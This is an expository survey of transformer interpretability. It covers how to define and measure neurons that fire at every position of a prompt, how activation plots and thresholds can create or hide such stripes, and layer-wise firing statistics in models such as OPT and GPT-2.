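# Neurons that fire across a whole prompt in the late layers of transformer language models

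## What it means for a neuron to fire across a whole prompt

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes in a text called the prompt and predicts how it continues. It contains many thousands of small units called neurons, each of which takes a separate value at every word or word fragment of the prompt. Some neurons are active from the beginning of the prompt to the end, whatever the word. In a plot of the values for a single prompt, with the text running down the page and the neurons across it, these neurons appear as unbroken vertical stripes.

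Such a stripe is easy to see but hard to interpret, because the neuron might be responding to the subject of the text or might behave the same way on every text. Telling these cases apart requires some understanding of how a transformer computes and a rule for when a neuron counts as active, which researchers have to choose for most current models.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the prompt is its position. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in a small model such as GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector begins as a representation of the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer contains an attention block and a feedforward block (also known as an MLP) that add their outputs to it. Arora,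 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of attention and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ the output of the feedforward block. After the last layer the model converts the vector at each position into a prediction of the next token.

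Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. In the models discussed here, it moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at position 5 can pick up information from positions 1 to 4 but not from position 6. The feedforward block applies the same weights at every position, and its only input at each position is the vector there. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024) make this point in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* before they analyse any activations.

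A feedforward neuron does not carry its value from one position to the next, so it cannot switch on at the first word and then stay on. The model repeats the same calculation separately at each position, and for a striped neuron the result is positive every time. The cause must therefore lie in the neuron's own weights or in something that the vectors at all those positions share.

Backward-only attention also means that the vector at the first position carries information only about the first token. Many models put the same start marker in front of every prompt, so each neuron has the same value there whatever text follows. A neuron that responds to the content of the prompt therefore can't do so at the start marker, which is one reason to ask whether a neuron fires at all *or nearly all* positions.

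### The formula for a neuron

A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one hidden unit of a feedforward block, and its value is what goes into the block's final (down) projection. In the original transformer design each neuron has an input weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and an output weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual-stream vector at one position, after the rescaling that models usually apply before the block. The neuron's value is

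$$z = \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b),$$

with $b$ a constant that many recent models leave out. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The neuron then adds $z\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, and the output of the whole block is the sum of these contributions, plus at most a constant. Since ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, single neurons are more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them, which is the case that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) makes for studying them one at a time.

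A ReLU neuron fires when its value is positive. Otherwise its value is zero and it adds nothing to the residual stream. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), who studied Meta's OPT models in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, call the notion of firing trivial for this reason.

Most newer models have no such clean zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried feedforward blocks in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the same vector. The version with the widest use since then is SwiGLU:

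$$z = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

GEGLU, the variant used in Google's Gemma models, replaces Swish with $\text{GELU}(t) = t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In both variants, a neuron has three weight vectors instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the models in his comparison equal in size. The gated models did better on most tasks, and he did not claim to know why. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced the older kinds, and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use SwiGLU. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), so do DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2.

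### When does a gated neuron fire?

Swish and GELU are smooth approximations of ReLU, and for large inputs of either sign they behave much like it. For moderately negative inputs they do not. Swish dips to about −0.28 before it climbs back towards zero, so a gate that ReLU would shut lets a little through with the sign reversed. The second factor can take any value at all. The signs of the two factors give four cases, here with arbitrary numbers:

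| Gate input | Second factor | Swish of gate input | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

None of these values is zero, so the neuron writes something to the residual stream in every row. Where the value is negative, it subtracts its output vector.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that separates the four cases. They ran OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on a little over 20 million tokens and recorded how often each neuron produced each combination of signs. One neuron in the final layer, number 9634, has an output vector that points towards the word "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its second factor negative, which makes its value negative. A rule that counts only values above zero would count the neuron as silent in at least those cases,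 although they include its largest value by magnitude, −5.12. The cases that made most sense to Gerstner and Schütze were those in which both factors were negative. In these cases "again" was often the correct next word, but the value never rose above 1.58, so a high threshold would exclude them.

The sign of a gated neuron's value is partly a convention. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that reversing the signs of both $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ leaves what the neuron does unchanged. However, the reversal flips the sign of the neuron's value at every position. If "firing" meant "above zero", it would turn a neuron that is silent throughout a prompt into a stripe. It makes more sense to compare the absolute value with a threshold, although this requires choosing the threshold.

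The choice of threshold can determine whether a neuron counts as nearly always active or only occasionally active. In *Darkness Visible*, a single-author preprint on the final layer of GPT-2 Small, Balogh (2026) counted activity over 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-2 uses GELU without a gate, so the problem is milder there than in a gated model, but one neuron (number 2123) still fired on 70.9% of tokens with the threshold at 0.1 and on 11.3% with the threshold at 1.0. Its values form two clusters, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, and the higher threshold falls between them.

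Other conventions avoid a fixed number. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to improve CATS, a method for speeding up gated models. CATS places its cut-off at a chosen percentile of the gate's output. This is useful for saving computation, but a separate percentile for each layer fixes in advance how much of the layer counts as active, so it can't show whether late layers are more active than early ones. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, prefer a rule they call top-p. At each position they keep the largest values, regardless of sign, until these add up to a fraction $p$ of the total size of all values in the vector, and treat the rest as inactive. The number of neurons that count as active can then vary between positions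 and layers.

No single definition of firing is correct. Here, a neuron *fires* at a position if its value is above a stated threshold, which is zero for ReLU neurons. For other neurons, the threshold has to be reported with the result, along with whether it applies to the value or its absolute value.

### The activation matrix

A layer's activations on one prompt form a matrix, which Dong and colleagues call $Z$, with a row for each position and a column for each neuron. A stripe is a column of $Z$ in which the neuron fires at every position. The matrix for a layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 columns, but four tokens and five neurons are enough to show how the usual measures work. The table below uses invented values for a layer of ReLU neurons on the prompt "The cat sat down". Its last column gives the length of each row as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

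| Position | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 | Length of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 cat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 sat | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 down | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The simplest measure is the share of positions at which neuron $j$ fires. With $S$ positions and threshold $\theta$ it is

$$f_j = \frac{1}{S}\,\#\{\,i : Z_{ij} > \theta\,\}.$$

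For θ = 0, this gives 100% for N1 and N2, 50% for N3, 25% for N4 and 0% for N5. N1 and N2 are *token-wide* on this prompt because they fire at all of its positions.

The second measure, relative activation, divides each value by the length of its row:

$$\bar{Z}_{ij} = \frac{Z_{ij}}{\lVert Z_{i} \rVert_2}.$$

| Position | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
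| 2 cat | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 sat | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 down | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relative activation shows how large a neuron's value is compared with the rest of its layer at that position. The raw values at "down" are half of those at "sat", but their relative activations are identical. Between "The" and "cat", the raw value of N2 drops from 3 to 2 while its relative activation more than doubles, mainly because N4's value of 9 at "The" raises the overall magnitude of that row and so shrinks the relative activations of the other neurons in it. Dong and colleagues use "flocking" to mean that tokens of one sequence share the same relatively strong neurons, which is a pattern in this second table. Flocking concerns a neuron's rank within its layer, so a neuron can fire at every position without being part of the pattern.

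N1 is such a neuron, or close to it. Under a top-p rule with $p$ = 0.5, it is not active at any position. At "The", N4 alone supplies 9 of a total of 16. At the other positions, N2 supplies the required half, together with N3 at "cat", so N2 is active at three of the four positions. The same matrix therefore has two stripes with a threshold of zero but, strictly speaking, none under top-p.

Summaries over a whole prompt can also make a neuron that fires once look like one that fires throughout. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores a neuron on a string by averaging its values over the tokens. On the toy matrix that average is 1.63 for N1 and 2.25 for N4, so N4, which fired once, outranks N1, which fired at every word. Dong and colleagues instead take the length of each column of relative activations, which is 0.92 for N1 and 0.90 for N4. Either score can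 be sensible for ranking neurons by overall strength, but neither can establish that a neuron fired across the prompt.

Columns like N4's occur in real models. Voita and colleagues found neurons that activate only at the first few positions. When they looked for neurons that detect particular tokens, they did not count the start marker, because for many neurons it accounted for most of the activations.

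### Always-on and prompt-specific neurons

One prompt cannot tell N1 and N2 apart, since both fire at every position of it. Suppose the same layer now processes a line of computer code, "import numpy as np", again as four tokens, and suppose it produces the shares in the second row:

| Share of positions at which the neuron fires | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat sat down" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
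| "import numpy as np" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Both prompts pooled | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

N1 is token-wide again. If it were token-wide on almost every prompt, it would be an *always-on* neuron. N2 and N5 are *prompt-specific*, meaning they are token-wide on some prompts and mostly silent on others. Here their firing distinguishes an English sentence from a line of Python, and similar neurons could carry information about a text's language, subject or format. An always-on neuron fires whatever the text is, so its firing can't carry this information, but the size of its value could, because that can vary from prompt to prompt.

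In the pooled row, N2, N3 and N5 all fire at half of the positions, but N3 switches on and off within each prompt and the other two never do. Similarly, an activation frequency measured over millions of tokens does not show which of these patterns produced it unless it is close to 0% or 100%. Otherwise, distinguishing the patterns requires keeping the prompts separate.

### Changing a neuron's value

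These measures describe values that occur while the model runs, but they do not show whether the model's output depends on those values. To test that, researchers change the values. In *ablation*, they replace a neuron's value with zero, its average, or another fixed value, and look for changes in the predictions. In *activation patching*, they copy a value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For instance, they could feed the toy model the line of code but give N2 the values it had on the sentence about the cat. If the predictions then moved towards English prose, N2 would be one of the causes of the difference between the two runs.

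The type of ablation matters a lot for always-on neurons. In the extreme case where a neuron's value is 1.5 at every position of every prompt, replacing it with its average changes nothing. Replacing it with zero removes the same vector, $1.5\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, from every position, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Arora and colleagues, who mostly use averages, give this as the drawback of zeroing, the simpler method. Damage after zeroing would show that the rest of the model relies on the constant, but it would not show that the neuron computes anything about the prompt. A prompt-specific neuron that is silent on most texts has an average near zero, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

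An experimenter also has to decide where in the prompt to intervene. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate units, so the toy layer has twenty units, and silencing N2 throughout the prompt means changing four of them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* zeroes its chosen neurons at every position except the first, which serves as an attention sink, a position that receives much of the attention weight whatever token is there.

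With these definitions, we can measure what share of a layer's neurons fire at all or nearly all positions of a prompt, at a stated threshold, and how many of those do so on almost every prompt. We can also compare the late layers, meaning the last third of a model's layers unless a study defines them differently, with the layers before them. Using these measurements to infer where the model does its computation is harder, because a full column in $Z$ shows that a neuron added something to the residual stream at every position but not whether later layers used it.

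## What activation plots of single prompts show

The most direct way to look for neurons that fire across a whole prompt is to plot one layer's activation matrix, where each such neuron appears as a stripe. The clearest published plots show stripes in nearly every layer of two models, both early and late. The claim that stripes are specific to late layers comes from a much weaker set of plots, whose author selected the neurons by their activity before plotting them.

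### Flocking in Llama 2 and Gemma

Dong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B a passage from PG-19, a collection of old books. For layer 10 of each model, they plotted the relative activations of the first 512 neurons over the first 512 tokens, using colour to show magnitude. The dark vertical streaks in both plots show flocking, in which some neurons stay strongly active relative to the rest of their layer.

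A neuron's number within its layer has no meaning, so the first 512 neurons are in effect an arbitrary sample. These plots are more trustworthy than most because nobody chose the neurons for being active. But the sample covers only about 5% of the 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama 2 7B, and 2% of the 24,576 in a layer of Gemma 7B.

The colour shows an activation's size but not its sign, so a neuron that alternates between 3 and −3 produces the same streak as one that stays at 3. Dong, Acun and colleagues (2025) include the absolute value explicitly in the formula when they apply the same measure to newer models in *Scalable LLM Reasoning Acceleration with Low-rank Distillation*.

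The strongest streaks also come from only a few neurons. Dong and colleagues scored every neuron by its relative activation over a whole PG-19 sequence and sorted the scores. In every layer of both models, a handful of neurons scored far higher than the rest. The heatmaps are good evidence that some neurons stay strongly active across a long text, but little evidence that a large part of the layer does.

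Dong and colleagues report flocking in "virtually all" feedforward layers and show heatmaps for all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and all 28 of Gemma 7B. The streaks are easier to see in Gemma, while activity in Llama 2 is spread over more neurons. Their main example is layer 10, which falls in the first third of Llama 2 and at the start of the middle third of Gemma, so it is not a late layer in either model.

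This makes it unlikely that stripes first appear near the output, but late layers could still have more of them. "Virtually all" is a judgement by eye, and nobody counted the stripes in each layer. Dividing each row by its length also removes any difference in overall magnitude between layers. If late layers had many more neurons slightly above a fixed threshold at every token, these heatmaps might not show it.

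*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds that even the first layer of GPT-2 Small has neurons that depend on properties of the context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Such properties usually hold for a whole document, so a neuron that tracks one is a good candidate for a prompt-specific stripe, although the evidence for these neurons did not come from a heatmap.

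### Do other prompts produce the same streaks?

One heatmap cannot separate always-on neurons from prompt-specific ones, so Dong and colleagues compared texts. They took samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ranked the neurons of each layer by their strength over each sample. They then kept the top $k$ neurons and measured how far the sets from two samples overlapped. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity,

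$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one text's top four neurons are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another's are 3, 4, 5 and 6, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33.

The similarity was low in the vast majority of layers of both models, except when $k$ was large. The neurons that dominate a layer on one article are mostly different from those that dominate it on another. This fits prompt-specific neurons better than always-on ones.

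The exception for large $k$ arises partly because large sets overlap by chance. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $q$ of a layer have an expected similarity of about $q/(2-q)$. This is 0.05 when each set holds a tenth of the neurons, 0.33 when it holds half and 0.82 when it holds nine tenths. High similarity between large sets is therefore not evidence that the texts have anything in common.

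Low overlap does not rule out always-on neurons either, because those with modest values might never enter the top $k$.

A later test on Llama 3 8B suggests that a fair part of the ranking is in fact common to different texts. Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues (2025), in *GLASS*, wanted to know how well one can predict which half of a layer's neurons will be the most active on a piece of text. They compared three predictions with a reference set measured afterwards:

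| Source of the prediction | Mean Jaccard similarity to the reference | Approximate share of the reference neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 0.527 | 69% |
| Other WikiText passages alone | 0.510 | 68% |
| Both combined | 0.604 | 75% |
| Random half of the layer | 0.33 | 50% |

The last row and the last column follow from the arithmetic above. Unrelated passages did almost as well as the prompt itself, so some neurons must activate fairly strongly on most Wikipedia text. Combining the two sources improved the result, so the prompt adds information that the other passages lack. Since those passages also came from Wikipedia, part of the common ranking could be specific to encyclopaedic prose.

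This is consistent with the earlier result, because two sets that each contain half a layer's neurons can overlap more than the chance level of 0.33 even when their top ten neurons are very different. Sattarifard and colleagues also observe that the ranking from a short prompt drifts as the model writes a long answer, so a stripe over twenty tokens may well end later.

Comparable heatmaps for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Recent papers that build on flocking mostly use it to prune models, where there is little reason to plot the raw pattern. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) plots the first 50 neurons of LLaMA-3, unsorted, across all 32 layers as the model reaches the end of selected words. This plot can't show a stripe, which is visible only when every token of the prompt lies along one axis. The paper also deals largely with hidden states, the vectors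 that pass from layer to layer, so its "neurons" are probably entries of the residual stream rather than feedforward units.

### Plots of small GPT-2 models

Older plots of much smaller models show a different kind of pattern. In the 2020 post *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, Alammar gave DistilGPT2 the prompt "1, 2, 3" and let it continue with "4, 5, 6". DistilGPT2 has six layers of 3,072 neurons each. Alammar looked closely at layer 4, where the correct digits rose to the top of the model's predictions. This layer is in the last third of the model if the count starts from 0, as it does elsewhere in the post.

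The plot covers the first 400 neurons at the five generated tokens and colours only positive values. Most of it is blank. Alammar found it hard to interpret and grouped neurons with similar values into clusters. One cluster fired most strongly when the model produced a number and another when it produced a comma. In a third, the values rose as the count went up. The largest one or two clusters were mostly inactive. The clearest pattern in this late layer therefore followed the type of token, though such a pattern is particularly easy to see in a sequence that alternates between numbers and commas.

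Alammar then turned to non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations by a small number of *factors*. Each factor has a strength at every token and a weight for every neuron, none of them negative. Adding up the factors gives back an approximation of the original table:

$$Z_{ij} \approx \sum_{r} h_{ir}\, w_{rj}.$$

Here $h_{ir}$ is the strength of factor $r$ at position $i$ and $w_{rj}$ is the weight of neuron $j$ in that factor.

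With two factors for all six layers together, one followed the numbers in the counting sequence and the other followed the commas. The first drew on 5,449 of the model's 18,432 neurons and the second on 8,542, with 4,365 in both. A neuron that fired at every token would need some weight in each factor, so it would be among these 4,365, about 24% of the model's neurons. Many of them may have had only tiny weights or fired at just a few tokens of each type, so 24% is a loose upper limit on the share of neurons that the two factors could represent as stripes.

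The same difficulty affects the examples in *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021), the later paper on Alammar's software library. *Ecco* breaks down the activations of layer 0 on a passage from Dostoyevsky's *Notes from Underground* into ten factors. One seems to correspond to pronouns. Others cover the beginning, middle and end of the passage, which Alammar takes as a sign that some neurons are sensitive to position. A neuron with equal weights in the beginning, middle and end factors could fire throughout the passage, even though no single factor covers all of it. Factor plots help find groups of neurons that vary together, but they can split a stripe into pieces.

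Neither work claims that late layers contain more token-wide neurons. Alammar advises researchers to treat visualisations as a starting point for testable hypotheses.

Some late-layer neurons in larger models also respond to specific words. Arora and colleagues list short descriptions of individual neurons, many in layers 27 to 31. Neuron 13110 in layer 31 takes negative values on the word "is" before a definition. Neuron 1834 in the same layer responds to conjunctions, especially "but". Such descriptions usually cover only where a neuron responds most strongly, so these neurons could still fire weakly everywhere else. Still, the descriptions suggest that not all neurons in a late layer fire evenly across a prompt.

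Some plots of neurons contain bands that don't represent activity across tokens. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, a researcher restores individual values in a damaged run and measures how far the right answer recovers. The researcher can then plot the results with every neuron in the model as a dot and the layers stacked on top of each other. A horizontal band in this plot means that many neurons in one layer matter for the answer, while a vertical band means that neurons with similar numbers matter in several layers. Neither band shows that any neuron fired throughout the prompt.

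### The claim about GPT-J's last layer

The blog post *Peering into LLM models* shows activation plots for GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and 16,384 neurons in each. The main prompt gives three short sequences with their continuations, such as the days of the week, and then asks for the word after "apple, banana, cherry". The model answers "mango". According to the post, neurons in the early layers respond to single tokens or switch between positive and negative, but by layer 27, the last, many are "solidly lighting up" for the complete prompt. The author suggests that this may be where the model does the logical deduction.

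The plots show a filtered selection of neurons, not a random sample. The author's code kept a neuron only if its value was above 3 or below 0 for at least one token, which left 50 to 500 neurons per layer. The plots show 20 to 30 of these, less than 0.2% of a layer. A plot can therefore be full of solid neurons even if they are very rare in the layer.

Any neuron that was above 3 at every token, or below 0 at every token, must have passed the selection filter, so if at most 500 neurons passed, at most 3% of the layer can have been solid in the post's sense. Neurons that stayed between 0 and 3 throughout would not count as solid, although they fire at every position if the threshold is zero.

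The colours also make neurons that are almost off look active. Values above 3.5 appear red, those from 3 to 3.5 orange, those from 0 to 3 grey, and those below 0 blue. GPT-J uses GELU without a gate, and GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so a solid blue neuron stays almost completely off. This is also true if the plotted values come from before the activation function, because GELU maps negative inputs to values near zero. A neuron with a steady value of −0.01 would count as active across the whole prompt, but one with a steady value of 2.9 would not appear at all.

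The number of selected neurons is puzzling. In a GELU model, most neurons should have a slightly negative value somewhere in a prompt of roughly a hundred tokens, so the stated rule should have selected most of the layer's neurons. Either the code used a different rule or it recorded something other than the final neuron values.

The trend in the plots could be real, since the author applied the same rule at every depth. But if activation values grow larger in the last layers, a fixed cut-off at 3 will turn more cells red there even if each neuron fires on the same number of tokens. The post also doesn't compare its sequence puzzles with ordinary prose, so it gives no reason to connect the solid neurons with deduction. The plots are reason enough to do a proper count, but they support few conclusions about late layers.

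### How display choices create and erase stripes

Even when neurons are sampled fairly, the same activations can produce very different plots. The table below gives invented values for five neurons of a gated layer at four positions. Neuron D has one very large value, at the first position, and neuron C changes sign from one token to the next.

| Position | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
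| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose that a cell looks dark when its displayed value reaches at least half of the top of the colour scale. Suppose also that the typical size of these neurons' values in other texts is 2 for A, 0.1 for B, 3 for C, 10 for D and 0.1 for E. Seven reasonable ways of plotting the matrix then give the following stripes:

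| Values in the plot | Top of colour scale | Columns dark at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 40, the largest value | none |
| Raw | 4 | A |
| Raw | 2 | A and B |
| Absolute | 4 | A and C |
| Absolute, each position divided by the length of its row | 1 | none, but A and C from position 2 on |
| Absolute, each neuron divided by its largest value in the prompt | 1 | A, B, C and E |
| Absolute, each neuron divided by its typical size in other texts | 10 | B |

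The first row of the table shows the effect of a single outlier, and real models have far more extreme ones. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studies massive activations, in which the residual-stream vector at the first token grows hundreds or thousands of times larger than those at other tokens. It traces them mainly to the feedforward block of one layer. A linear colour scale that includes such a token leaves the rest of the plot blank. Researchers usually cap the scale for this reason, and whether B, with its steady value of 1, is visible then depends on the cap.

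Dong and colleagues divide each position's activation vector by its length, which keeps the outlier from affecting the other rows. Within row 1, however, D reduces A's relative activation to 0.05, compared with 0.53 in the later rows, so A's stripe starts only at the second position.

Scaling each neuron by its own maximum within the prompt is the riskiest choice. It removes the differences in size between neurons, so E looks as dark as A even though E is barely active. Any neuron with a nearly constant value appears as a stripe, even if that value is only 0.001.

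Dividing each activation by the neuron's typical size in other texts shows which neurons are unusually active on this prompt. Neuron A disappears from the plot because a value of 2 is ordinary for it, while neuron B stands out because it is ten times as active as usual. Of the seven displays, this is the most useful for finding prompt-specific neurons, but it would be misleading about how many neurons fire at every position.

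Selection can have a larger effect than any of these. Suppose 30 of a layer's 3,072 neurons, about 1%, are token-wide on some prompt. If a researcher plots the 50 neurons with the highest average value and all 30 are among them, 60% of the columns are stripes. Choosing neurons by their highest value at any single token selects more neurons with one spike. If the cut-off is fixed, more neurons pass it as the prompt gets longer, and the strength of the selection bias can differ between layers, so a change in the plots from layer to layer may come from the filter.

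### How many stripes would appear by chance?

Some neurons will fire at every token of a short prompt by luck. The simplest baseline treats each neuron at each position as an independent coin toss. If a neuron fires with probability $p$ at each of $S$ positions, it fires at all of them with probability $p^S$, and a layer of $m$ neurons should contain $m\,p^S$ stripes on average. For a layer of GPT-2 Small, $p$ = 0.5 and a prompt of ten tokens, that gives

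$$3072 \times 0.5^{10} = \frac{3072}{1024} = 3.$$

Three stripes in such a plot would therefore be unremarkable. Accepting neurons that miss one token multiplies the number by eleven, to 33, because there are ten ways to miss exactly one. The result also depends heavily on the firing rate and the length of the prompt:

| Chance of firing at each position | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
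| 50% | 3 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 70% | 87 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 90% | 1,071 | 16 | under 0.001 |
| 99% | 2,778 | 1,859 | 18 |

Long prompts are much better evidence than short ones, because an unbroken column over 512 tokens is very unlikely to occur by chance unless the neuron fires on almost every token whatever the text.

Real activations don't meet the assumptions of this calculation. Neurons fire at different rates. If half of the 3,072 fire at 10% of positions and half at 90%, the average is still 50%, but the expected number of stripes on ten tokens rises from 3 to 536. A neuron's activations at different positions are also not independent, because attention gives neighbouring positions much of the same information, and a prompt often repeats words, which tend to affect a neuron in the same way each time. Neurons also vary together, so one prompt may have hundreds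 of stripes and the next very few, even when the average over many prompts is modest.

A better baseline keeps the prompt's tokens but removes their shared context. It replaces the entire row of activations at each position with the row for the same token at a similar position in another document, using a different document for every row. The resulting matrix has the right tokens in the right order, realistic firing rates and the usual correlations between neurons. Repeating this a thousand times with new documents gives the range of stripe counts to expect from the same tokens without a shared context.

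If 100 neurons each stay on throughout half of all documents and off throughout the rest, about 50 of them will be stripes in a real ten-token prompt. In the artificial matrix, each row comes from a document in which a given neuron has an even chance of being on, so the expected number of stripes is 100/1024, or about 0.1. The large gap shows that something about the whole document controls these neurons. A hundred always-on neurons would give 100 stripes in both matrices. There would correctly be no excess over the baseline, because their firing does not depend on the prompt.

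The method works less well for rare words, because few other documents contain them at a similar position. It also does not control for a token's immediate neighbours, which could keep a neuron on regardless of the wider text. Matching pairs of consecutive tokens instead of single tokens would test for that, but would require a much larger collection of documents. For the Llama 2 and Gemma heatmaps, the closest published substitute is the Jaccard comparison between WikiText samples, which distinguishes one text's strongest neurons from another's but does not measure how many neurons fire at every position.

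## How often neurons fire, layer by layer, in large samples of text

Counts over millions of tokens avoid the problems of selection and colour scale that affect single plots, because they include every neuron in a layer and apply the same rule to all. The broadest count found much more activity in the second half of Meta's OPT models than in the first. Results for GPT-2 and several newer models mostly show no such rise. All these counts measure how often a neuron fires, not whether it fires through a whole prompt.

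### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. All use ReLU, so the researchers only had to record whether each neuron's output was zero. They loaded one layer at a time onto a single GPU, which let them include the largest model. Their text came from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems and computer code, and most of their counts cover over 5 million tokens. To look for neurons that never fire, they used over 20 million tokens and added sources such as legal documents, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

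Many neurons in the first half of the models never fired. These "dead" neurons made up more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model. The second half of the models had essentially none. The remaining neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead ones. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often.

A dead neuron in this sense might still respond to something very rare. If it fires once per 100 million tokens on average, it has about an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 20 million. This hardly matters for stripes, because a neuron that fires so rarely can't fire across many whole prompts.

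A neuron that never fires cannot be token-wide, so in a layer with 70% dead neurons, at most 30% can be token-wide on any prompt in the sample. Late layers have no such limit, so they could contain more token-wide neurons, but the count of dead neurons does not show that they do. The count also compares only the two halves of the network, so it is weak evidence for a further rise in the last third.

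Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. A wide layer has enough neurons to give many of these patterns one each, and such a neuron is silent most of the time. In their account, later layers represent more abstract concepts, which are far too numerous to have a neuron each, so each neuron has to help represent several of them and fires more often. The counts are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it.

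OPT-350M breaks the pattern because it has no dead neurons. It is also the only model in the family that normalises its vectors after each attention and feedforward block instead of before. The difference between early and late layers may therefore depend on design details that have little to do with what the layers compute.

### Neurons that respond to tokens or positions

Many of the active neurons in the first half respond to only a few tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, most of which respond to variants of a single word. One in layer 5 fires on several spellings of "weather". Its output makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" less likely. Over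 80% of the detectors make their own trigger less likely in this way. A token detector would fire across a whole prompt only if the prompt repeated its trigger from beginning to end.

Voita and colleagues left the start marker out of this count, which prevents false detections. Suppose a neuron fires at the start marker of every document and at one arbitrary word in every thirtieth document. The start marker causes about 97% of its activations, so with the marker included, the neuron would look like a detector of a single token, even though nothing in the text itself consistently triggers it.

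Positional neurons are more relevant to stripes. To find them, Voita and colleagues ran documents of 2,048 tokens through the models and measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron fires. If $f^{(i)}$ is the neuron's firing rate at position $i$, $f$ its overall rate and $T$ the number of positions, this mutual information is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[f^{(i)}\log\frac{f^{(i)}}{f} + (1-f^{(i)})\log\frac{1-f^{(i)}}{1-f}\right].$$

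The mutual information between a neuron's firing and token position is zero if the neuron fires at the same rate at every position. It is 0.69, using natural logarithms, for a neuron that always fires at the first 1,024 of 2,048 positions and never afterwards. Voita and colleagues classify a neuron as positional if the value is above 0.05.

Some of the neurons above the cut-off switch on and off at fixed positions regardless of the text. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, the ranges of ten such neurons together cover every position. Others fire only before or only after a certain position. The largest models have no oscillating neurons, and their positional patterns are looser. Positional neurons occur both in the first third of the network and after it, but the later ones have weaker patterns.

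A neuron that fires only at the first 1,024 positions appears as a stripe on a heatmap of any shorter prompt, just as an always-on neuron does. Testing it on more short prompts would not reveal the difference, but testing it on a text longer than 1,024 tokens would.

### What a firing rate of 20% can mean

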